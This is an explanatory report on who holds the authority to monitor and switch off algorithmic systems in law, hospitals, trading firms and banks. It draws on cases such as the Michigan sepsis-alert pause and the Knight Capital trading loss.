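Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI statute in 2024 that would have required something closer to stewardship. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to run a risk management programme that specified the "principles, processes, and personnel" they used to find and reduce discrimination. They would also have had to review each system every year and let people appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, the legislature delayed the start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 while it argued over revisions. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how a state might draft such a duty than as a guide to current Colorado law.

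The statute pointed deployers to two voluntary texts. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more specific about stopping a system. Under it, organisations should have mechanisms, and people who understand that they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use. This comes close to defining a steward's power, but no organisation has to follow the framework unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Another ISO/IEC text, *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight and was still a draft when its comment period closed in February 2026.

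The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates roles most clearly, though it is also voluntary and addresses companies that build the most capable models. Signatories allocate four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must also provide staff, money, information and computing power to the people who hold these responsibilities. For deployers, Article 26 covers all these resources with the phrase "necessary support".

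### Reviewers, stewards and their employers

The table compares the texts by the role they require. (Later sections cover the rules for trading firms and banks, and those that governments set for their own agencies.)

| Text | A person in each decision? | A steward for the system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Partly. Deployers must assign overseers, monitor and suspend, but choose who holds which power |
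| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually only on request, after the decision | No |
| California's rules | No, but involving a person takes the decision outside the rules | No |
| Colorado's statute as passed in 2024 | On appeal, where technically feasible | Partly. The programme had to specify personnel |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | No | Partly. Management assigns roles and authorities |
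| NIST framework (voluntary) | No | Yes, including responsibility for deactivation |

In every row, the person's authority comes from the employer, who can also take it away. Suppose Marsh worked in an EU country after 2027 and suspended the model, and the chief executive ordered her to restart it. If the model did present a risk, the office would be breaking Article 26 and could face action from the authorities, but the article would give Marsh no right to keep the model switched off.

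She could report the breach to the authority, and the office could not lawfully punish her for it, because the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements. But that protection does not cover suspending the model, which might screen thousands more claims before the authority responded.

EU law gives much stronger protection to a comparable role, the data protection officer, which the GDPR requires many organisations to appoint. The officer reports to the highest level of management. The employer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. An AI overseer may have no such protection. But the officer's tasks are to advise and monitor, and they include no power to halt the processing of data, whereas an AI overseer may have a stop button.

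## How have hospitals put stewardship into practice?

American hospitals practise stewardship mainly through committees that approve predictive software before clinicians use it and review it afterwards. Most hospitals that use such software say that someone is accountable for evaluating it. There is much less evidence of stewards stopping a system in use. In the best-known case, the University of Michigan's committee switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, the same year as the *JAMA* proposal for algorithmic stewardship.

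### The Michigan sepsis alert

Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its patient-record software. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model there gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and a score of 6 triggered an alert.

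When COVID-19 patients began to fill the wards, nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable. The hospital's clinical AI committee, headed by the physician and informatics researcher Karandeep Singh, then paused the alerts, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The committee did not need Epic to change the model first.

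Singh and others later checked how far alerts had risen at Michigan and elsewhere. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, aligned the figures by the date of the first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
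|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but the model produced 43% more alerts a day. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts, because patients awaiting planned surgery are healthier than most and seldom trigger them. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier count of 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have another cause.

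### Dataset shift or sicker patients?

One possible cause is dataset shift. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of bacterial infection, and a model could learn to treat it as a warning of sepsis. In April 2020, a fever often meant COVID-19, so the unchanged model could overestimate the risk of bacterial sepsis in many patients at once.

The extra alerts may instead have been correct because the patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital would have to check how many of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the workload rose, but they did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the extra alerts were false.

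The committee did not have to settle this question before acting. Alerts that nurses have no time to answer do little good, even if they are accurate. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so a correct alert for a COVID-19 patient could prompt the wrong treatment. But pausing the alerts could delay treatment for some patients if the model would have caught their sepsis early. The case is good evidence that a hospital can stop a system within weeks of a change, but Wong and colleagues do not report what replaced the alerts or how patients fared without them, so it is unclear whether patients benefited.

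### What the nurses could not see

Nurses gave the first warning. The table suggests that a dashboard could have helped if it had tracked the share of patients with an alert, which rose sooner than total alerts. The total looked normal in the week of the first case and the week after because falling patient numbers hid the change. A trigger set at 1.5 times the usual share would have gone off in the third week, the week before Michigan paused the alerts. However, these figures combine 24 hospitals, and a good threshold is easier to choose in hindsight.

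Nurses notice when alerts go off too often, but they cannot easily tell when the model has missed a case. Another study of the model at Michigan, summarised by the NHLBI (the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute), examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations that involved sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in about 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. The model was therefore already performing poorly before the pandemic.

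Part of the disappointing result comes from how the researchers defined sepsis. They used criteria from the CDC and Medicare, while the developer had relied on whether patients received treatment for sepsis. This matters because a model can learn to detect the treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. A hospital that measured accuracy over the whole stay might conclude that the alert worked when it was mostly flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

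A hospital also cannot rely on results from other hospitals. Researchers compared the Epic sepsis model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters, and found that it varied, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give staff and committees separate tasks because the two groups see different things. The table shows one example for each of their three kinds of dataset shift.

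| What changes | Example | Task for the committee | Task for front-line staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care became less accurate when the data software changed | Check how the model reads its data before a new system starts, then watch its inputs and outputs | Report models that behave differently after an update |
| Patients and setting | A rheumatoid arthritis model scored 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Run the model silently first, without showing clinicians its output | Report outputs that make less sense in the new setting |
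| Behaviour | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold when Medicare changed its codes and payment categories | Ask clinical and administrative groups about coming changes, and monitor accuracy | Report small changes in practice that could affect the model |

Most of these changes begin with someone who has no reason to think about a predictive model, such as an IT manager planning an update. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want routine IT procedures to flag any change that affects the data a model receives. For unexpected events such as a new disease, they recommend open channels for clinicians to report problems. Michigan's committee learned of the problem from clinicians' reports.

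### A committee for each algorithm at UW Health

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with a separate working group for each algorithm. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), who helped to run the programme, explain in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* that this was not enough. Each group knew its own model well, but nobody had an overview of all the models or applied the same standards to them.

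UW Health therefore created a central committee and kept the small groups as its sub-committees. The central committee includes a law professor with expertise in ethics, and it reports to the clinical and informatics leadership. Anyone who wants to introduce a model fills in the first part of a form. If the central committee takes up the proposal, it commissions a sub-committee with the relevant expertise to complete the form. UW Health tests each model on its own patients' data and considers both accuracy and practical measures, such as how often alarms will go off. The sub-committee keeps meeting after the launch to monitor the model.

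By August 2022, UW Health counted ten deployments, two retirements and one refusal across nine applications. The refused model had performed too poorly in testing to be used. The two retired models had worked properly, but the hospital no longer needed them. One predicted crowded days in an emergency department so managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the department increased staffing on all days, so the prediction no longer affected staffing.

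Liao and colleagues distinguish retiring a model from removing one for errors or poor performance, and they list no removals. The tally is evidence that the committee could keep a weak model out of use and retire an obsolete one. It does not show whether the committee would stop a failing model that clinicians were using, as Michigan's committee did. With only ten deployments, there may have been no such failure.

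### Checkpoints at Duke, and an executive in San Diego

Duke University Health System requires models to pass checkpoints during development and introduction. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) compare these checkpoints to regulatory stop points in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model based on systematic*. The programme covered 52 models when Duke's team described it. Duke's programme was one of only two frameworks in Hussein and colleagues' comparison to cover all seven areas of governance they identified, from organisational structure to monitoring.

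Even a hospital with strict checkpoints needs people to monitor models in use. The figure of 52 measures the programme's reach, but not how many models failed a checkpoint or later lost approval.

Some health systems have also made one executive responsible for AI. Singh, formerly of Michigan, is the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, according to NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *From Clinician to Chief Health AI Officer* (2025). The job title alone does not show whether the officer has the authority to switch off a tool or must first persuade the department that uses it.

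### What hospitals report about themselves

The best national figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Using this survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Their US government data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, defines predictive AI to include older statistical models as well as machine learning.

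In 2024 the association asked for the first time who was accountable for evaluating these models. Hospitals could choose several answers:

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support, or another general committee | 56% |
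| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

When asked about evaluating models, almost every hospital named at least one person or group, 74% named more than one, and 38% named at least four. With so many involved, each may assume that another is watching the models. Because the question was about evaluation, a hospital could also truthfully name a committee that has no power to stop a model from being used.

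Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same survey to measure how many hospitals check and monitor such models. In 2024, 70.7% of hospitals with these models had checked most or all of them for accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% had checked most or all of them for bias, up from 45%. Only 58.1% monitored or re-evaluated most or all of their models after introducing them, though this is the task closest to stewardship.

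Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report slightly lower shares from the same survey, probably because they included hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. They found that about 47% of hospitals with predictive models applied all three practices to most or all of those models, and 33% applied none of them that widely.

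Hospitals with weak evaluation still adopted newer tools. Among those that did none of the three checks, 28% already used generative AI in their record systems, for tasks such as drafting messages to patients. The share was 61% among hospitals that did only one check and 40% among those that did all three. Hospitals that did all three were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year, which may mean that their checks slowed them down.

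Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for known differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't, but they could not check whether hospitals that reported monitoring did it well. As with antibiotic stewardship, stricter measures might make hospitals look much worse. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept questions on AI in its 2026 survey form, so it should be possible to follow the trend, though not how well hospitals do the work.

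### From guidance to a voluntary certificate

The Joint Commission, which pressed hospitals to adopt antibiotic stewardship, has so far chosen encouragement for AI. It worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops good practice with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 the two organisations published Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which lists seven elements of responsible use:

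1. policies and governance structures
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and limits on data use
4. continuing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training.

The first element includes designating one or more people with suitable technical expertise to lead the use of AI across the organisation, and reporting regularly to its board. Under the fourth element, a hospital should specify who monitors its tools locally. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. Before signing a contract, hospitals should also discuss with vendors who will do the monitoring.

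This covers much of a steward's job, but the sections on governance and monitoring recommend reporting continuing errors to leadership and vendors without specifying who may switch off a tool. At a hospital that did only this, a committee in Michigan's position might have had to wait for an answer while the alerts continued.

In 2026 CHAI followed the guidance with more detailed playbooks. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed to the playbooks, which cover topics including organisational structure and managing outside suppliers. Days later, the Joint Commission launched a certification programme. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, even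 if the commission does not accredit it. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not any particular product.

The commission considered stricter rules on roles and responsibilities but left these to each organisation. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive in June 2026 that an early version was more prescriptive about who should sit on the governing group. The commission then considered small hospitals, where the chief operating officer might also repair the boiler and draw patients' blood. It did not want to require seven specialists to approve one ultrasound machine.

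That is a good reason not to require seven specialists, but a weaker reason not to require one named person. A small hospital can write down who may switch off an alert at night, even if that person also has other duties. The federal rule on antibiotic stewardship already requires something comparable of hospitals of all sizes. However, a stricter standard might have led small hospitals to ignore the certificate, since it is voluntary.

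Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first network to earn the certificate. Its announcement describes a formal governance structure, staff training and ongoing monitoring of its tools, but gives no example of a tool that the network restricted or stopped. The certificate is too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals find faults sooner than others.

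### Tools that no committee sees

A committee can oversee only the tools it knows about. UW Health was confident that it had found the models its staff built and the products vendors marketed as algorithms. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it might have missed AI inside broader products that vendors did not advertise as algorithms. A hospital that buys scheduling software, for instance, may not realise that the software predicts which patients will miss their appointments.

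Such gaps are likely to be common, because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the companies that supply their record systems, according to Chang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump that large in one year may partly reflect changes in how hospitals answered the question. Even so, a hospital that does not know who made a model will struggle to report a fault to the right company.

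The way hospitals buy equipment adds to the problem. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, point out that departments have traditionally chosen their own technology. If they buy AI the same way, nobody sees the organisation's risks as a whole. The Joint Commission partly addresses this in its certification by expecting hospitals to keep a register of the products they use and track changes to them.

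UW Health's committee deliberately covers only systems that affect clinical care, so it leaves out a model that predicts whether patients will pay their bills. It may also leave out AI in an approved medical device if the hospital cannot modify the model and others have measured its performance well. This saves effort, but such a model may still perform worse on local patients, and the hospital could stop using it.

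### What monitoring costs, and why small hospitals struggle

Few hospitals have published what their programmes cost, but a rough estimate of the staff time is possible. Suppose a hospital had 52 models, as Duke did, and gave each a sub-committee like those at UW Health. If each sub-committee had eight members and met for an hour every three months, the meetings alone would take 52 × 8 × 4 = 1,664 hours of staff time a year, close to one full-time job. Preparing the figures would take more time. A hospital can reduce the total by having one group cover several similar models, or by reviewing low-risk tools less often, as the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest.

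Small and independent hospitals have less time for this work. Hussein and colleagues found that published frameworks tend to assume a large academic health system with experts in AI, statistics and hospital IT. They propose a five-level scale, from improvised to leading, so that each hospital can set a target it has the resources to meet. Chang and colleagues report survey results that show a wide gap among hospitals that use predictive AI.

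| Done for most or all models, 2024 | Hospitals in a multi-hospital system | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Checked for accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Checked for bias | 62% | 31% |
| Monitored or re-evaluated after introduction | 62% | 38% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals checking their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI (37% do, against 86% of hospitals in systems), so fewer of their patients are exposed to unchecked models than one might infer from these shares.

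Money and staff would not solve the whole problem, because a small hospital also has too few patients to detect a fault quickly. Suppose a model normally catches 60% of sepsis cases and a change in the data cuts this to 45%. With n cases, the standard error of the usual rate is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / n)

Michigan had 2,552 sepsis cases in ten months, or about 255 a month. With one month of cases, the standard error is 0.031, so the drop of 15 percentage points would be about 4.9 standard errors. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and the same sepsis rate, about 7%, would have around six cases a month. The drop would be less than one standard error after one month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 2.6 standard errors after a year. The small hospital would need more than three and a half years to gather evidence as strong as Michigan would have after one month.

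Counting alerts is easier because the hospital does not have to wait to learn which patients had sepsis. A small hospital could track the share of patients with an alert and also listen to its nurses, and it would probably notice a change as large as the one in 2020. But this would not reveal that a model had begun to miss more cases if the number of alerts stayed the same.

Small hospitals could also combine their data or let the vendor do the monitoring, which the Joint Commission and CHAI allow. A vendor with data from hundreds of hospitals could detect a general drop in accuracy within days. But an average across hospitals can hide a model's failure at a single hospital. The hospital would also depend on the company that sold the model to report that the model had stopped working.

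## How do trading firms and banks assign the power to stop an algorithm?

In the EU and the UK, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can do so. Banks divide responsibility for credit and fraud models among an owner, an independent validator and internal auditors, although American regulators loosened their guidance on this in April 2026. Together, these rules cover much of an algorithmic steward's job, though none of them uses the term. The trading rules are stricter, because a faulty trading algorithm can endanger the whole firm within an hour.

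### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is an account of that morning by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

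The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

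At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails to a group of staff that referred to SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order and so kept sending more. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly identify their source. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, produced no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

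The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Its eventual loss was about $10 million per minute of trading.

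### What Knight lacked

Knight had no procedure to guide staff in a serious incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they left the system running while they looked for the cause. In 2020, by contrast, Michigan's hospital committee paused the sepsis alerts before anyone knew whether the extra ones were false.

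Nobody at Knight had the job of reading the emails either. They arrived over 89 minutes, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted. The SEC believed the firm could have prevented the losses by monitoring these messages or by having someone double-check the installation.

Once trading had begun, even an alert steward would have been too slow to prevent all the damage. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold, reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account that collected them passed its $2 million limit within the first second. If the loss grew evenly, Knight would still have lost about $50 million if a person had stopped the system after five minutes. Only software that blocked orders at the limit could have acted in time. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one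 of its trading groups, but SMARS had none.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Someone responsible for all of the firm's trading algorithms would have had a reason to consider that risk.

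### The American rule and the chief executive's signature

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may assign certain compliance checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for the whole system.

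The rule requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify each year that they comply. This makes the chief executive answerable for the controls, but the rule relies on software to reject bad orders and does not require the firm to name anyone with the authority to halt trading.

Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The wording mattered less than the reviews behind it, which had never covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction. An annual signature can give a chief executive a reason to ask hard questions, but no one at Knight had asked about this risk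 before the nine people signed.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the firm had lost in the market. The SEC brought the case against the firm, not its chief executive.

### Europe's kill function

The EU regulates the power to stop an algorithm more directly. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The UK kept its own copy of the regulation after leaving the EU.

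The text, which the Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) before it had a number, also sets rules for the staff who oversee algorithmic trading. Compliance staff must always be in contact with whoever can use the kill function, or have direct access to it themselves, and must be able to contact the people responsible for each algorithm. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge traders whose algorithms disrupt the market. If an independent unit monitors trading, it must not report to the trader it monitors.

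The table compares these rules with the failures at Knight.

| What went wrong at Knight | What the EU rules require |
|---|---|
| One server missed the update and nobody checked | A person chosen by senior management reviews each material change in advance |
| Nobody acted on 97 emails | Monitoring systems alert staff within five seconds |
| The account's limit did not block orders | Software blocks orders that would breach the firm's risk thresholds |
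| Power Peg repeated orders without counting | Software disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member re-enables it |
| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting | The firm has a policy on using the kill function and a plan for shutting algorithms down, and tests its arrangements every year |

The first rule might not have saved Knight, because a technician can fail to install a change on one server even after a reviewer approves it. The fourth rule is unusual because it assigns the power to restart a system as well as to stop it, but it does not specify what the staff member must check before restarting.

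Cancelling open orders is only part of stopping an algorithm. Many of Knight's orders turned into trades almost at once, and a kill function cannot undo a trade. If the algorithm kept running, it would also send new orders to replace the cancelled ones. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how to shut down the algorithm itself and manage any remaining positions. They must be able to carry out the shutdown without disrupting the market.

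The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems may combine switches and procedures instead of using one button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders immediately. This test is useful for other organisations, because a steward who must persuade three departments to act does not have the power to stop an algorithm, even if the charter grants it. But the regulation lets each firm choose who makes the decision and whether that person needs approval.

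### What supervisors have found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market, and that governance had improved since a similar review in 2018.

At some firms, nobody had properly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls on orders and trades. Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some did not list who was approved to operate each one. Some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders. The FCA later disclosed that it had asked two firms for formal attestations to make sure they improved (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

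These are mostly faults in paperwork, but they matter in an emergency, when someone who sees an algorithm malfunctioning needs to know whom to call. The FCA's published findings do not cover kill functions, so they don't show how quickly the ten firms could stop an algorithm.

ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms across the EU in 2024, following a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had built automatic checks into their trading, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls the way firms implemented and governed these checks "often divergent and not always robust".

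ESMA's non-binding briefing distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns a trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block stops the order, and ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader can dismiss it alone. Traders must also not be able to get round a hard block, for instance by splitting the order into smaller pieces. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance departments.

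ESMA also expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. In the US, the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, similarly criticised brokers that let a trading venue set their financial limits for them (*Market Access Rule*, findings from 2022).

### Three roles for a bank's models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments look fraudulent and how much capital to hold. Errors in these models seldom cause losses within minutes. A credit model that underestimates risk may look successful for a year or two, until borrowers start to default.

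In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It was the main American text on such models for 15 years, and it divided the work among three groups.

The model owner belonged to the business unit that used the model, such as the credit card department, and had "ultimate accountability" for the model's use and performance. The owner had to make sure the model went through validation and approval.

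Validators tested the model independently of the people who had built it. Under the guidance, this "effective challenge" depended on incentives, competence and influence. These correspond closely to fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power, three of the conditions for human oversight described earlier. The guidance also called for risk-control staff, who managed the validation, to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could let a bank use a model before validation was complete, but only temporarily and with other controls, such as a deadline.

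Internal auditors checked whether the owners and control staff were doing their jobs. They were not supposed to repeat the validation, and an auditor who had helped validate models could not also assess the overall arrangements.

The guidance made a persuasive case for separating these roles on the grounds that people who use a model are less likely to question results that favour them. If a credit model is too lenient, the lending department approves more loans and meets its targets, so its managers have little reason to look for a fault. They would probably complain much sooner about a model that was too strict. A bank that relied on complaints from users would therefore tend to miss the errors that favour them.

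This arrangement divides a steward's job between the model's owner, who answers for it and knows the business, and the control staff, who can restrict it and have less to lose by doing so. The division protects against an owner with a conflict of interest, but it can slow a decision because the person who first notices a fault may not have the authority to act.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge but is much less specific about who does what.

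| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A model owner is accountable for use and performance | Banks identify the individuals responsible for key activities, with no "model owner" |
| Challenge | Control staff should have authority to restrict models | Experts should have the standing and influence to bring about changes |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework | Generally does so where audit is part of the bank's practices |
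| Risk covered | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |

The new guidance still mentions limits on a model's use as a possible control but does not say who may impose them. It is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

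The guidance is also narrower in scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing to cover. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also withdrew older guidance on credit scoring models and on models that detect money laundering. They planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

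The agencies have a reasonable argument for flexibility, since a small bank with three simple models does not need the same controls as one with hundreds. But the guidance focuses on financial consequences and does not adequately cover harm to customers. A fraud model that wrongly freezes 500 accounts may cost the bank almost nothing while leaving 500 people unable to pay their bills. Consumer protection and fair lending laws still apply, but the guidance itself gives the bank little reason to assign someone to look for such errors.

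### A named executive in the UK

The UK has gone further in making individuals responsible. Since 2016, its senior managers regime has required banks to get regulators' approval for the people in their most senior posts and to write down each person's responsibilities. When a bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

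The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, linked this regime to models in principles that took effect in May 2024. The principles say that each bank with permission to calculate its capital requirements using its own models should identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. The regime also covers firms other than banks. The FCA found that some trading firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

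A bank may have hundreds of models, so this executive cannot practically be the steward of each one. The executive's job is to ensure that every model has someone who watches it and can restrict it. Personal liability is a stronger motive than Knight's annual certificate, which carried no evident consequence for the person who signed it. But liability may also encourage executives to collect signed statements from subordinates, like those Knight's chief executive had, as proof that they took reasonable steps.

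### What other fields can borrow

A trading firm with a faulty algorithm usually loses its own money and can see the loss within minutes. The algorithm can also harm others, as when Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% and some investors got worse prices. But Knight itself had by far the most obvious reason to stop the algorithm.

In the benefits office, the people harmed by errors are the claimants. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30 people a day, as in the earlier example, and the first appeals succeed after three months, or about 60 working days. By then the model will have wrongly flagged 1,800 people. Meanwhile, the office's accounts may even look better, because refusing claims saves money. An alert within five seconds is little use if the office has nothing it can measure that quickly.

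Some features of the trading rules would still work well elsewhere. Software can suspend a benefits model when the number of claims it flags in a day exceeds a hard limit, and keep it off until the steward restarts it. A contract can guarantee the right to suspend a provider's system without the provider's consent. EU trading firms must also be able to trace every order to the algorithm that sent it. Similarly, a benefits office that recorded which version of its model flagged each claim could find the claimants affected by a fault and reopen their cases.

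Stopping an algorithm is usually harder outside trading. A firm that stops trading gives up profit and may have risky positions to manage, but it can often wait to resume until it has found the fault. A benefits office has to keep paying people while its model is off.

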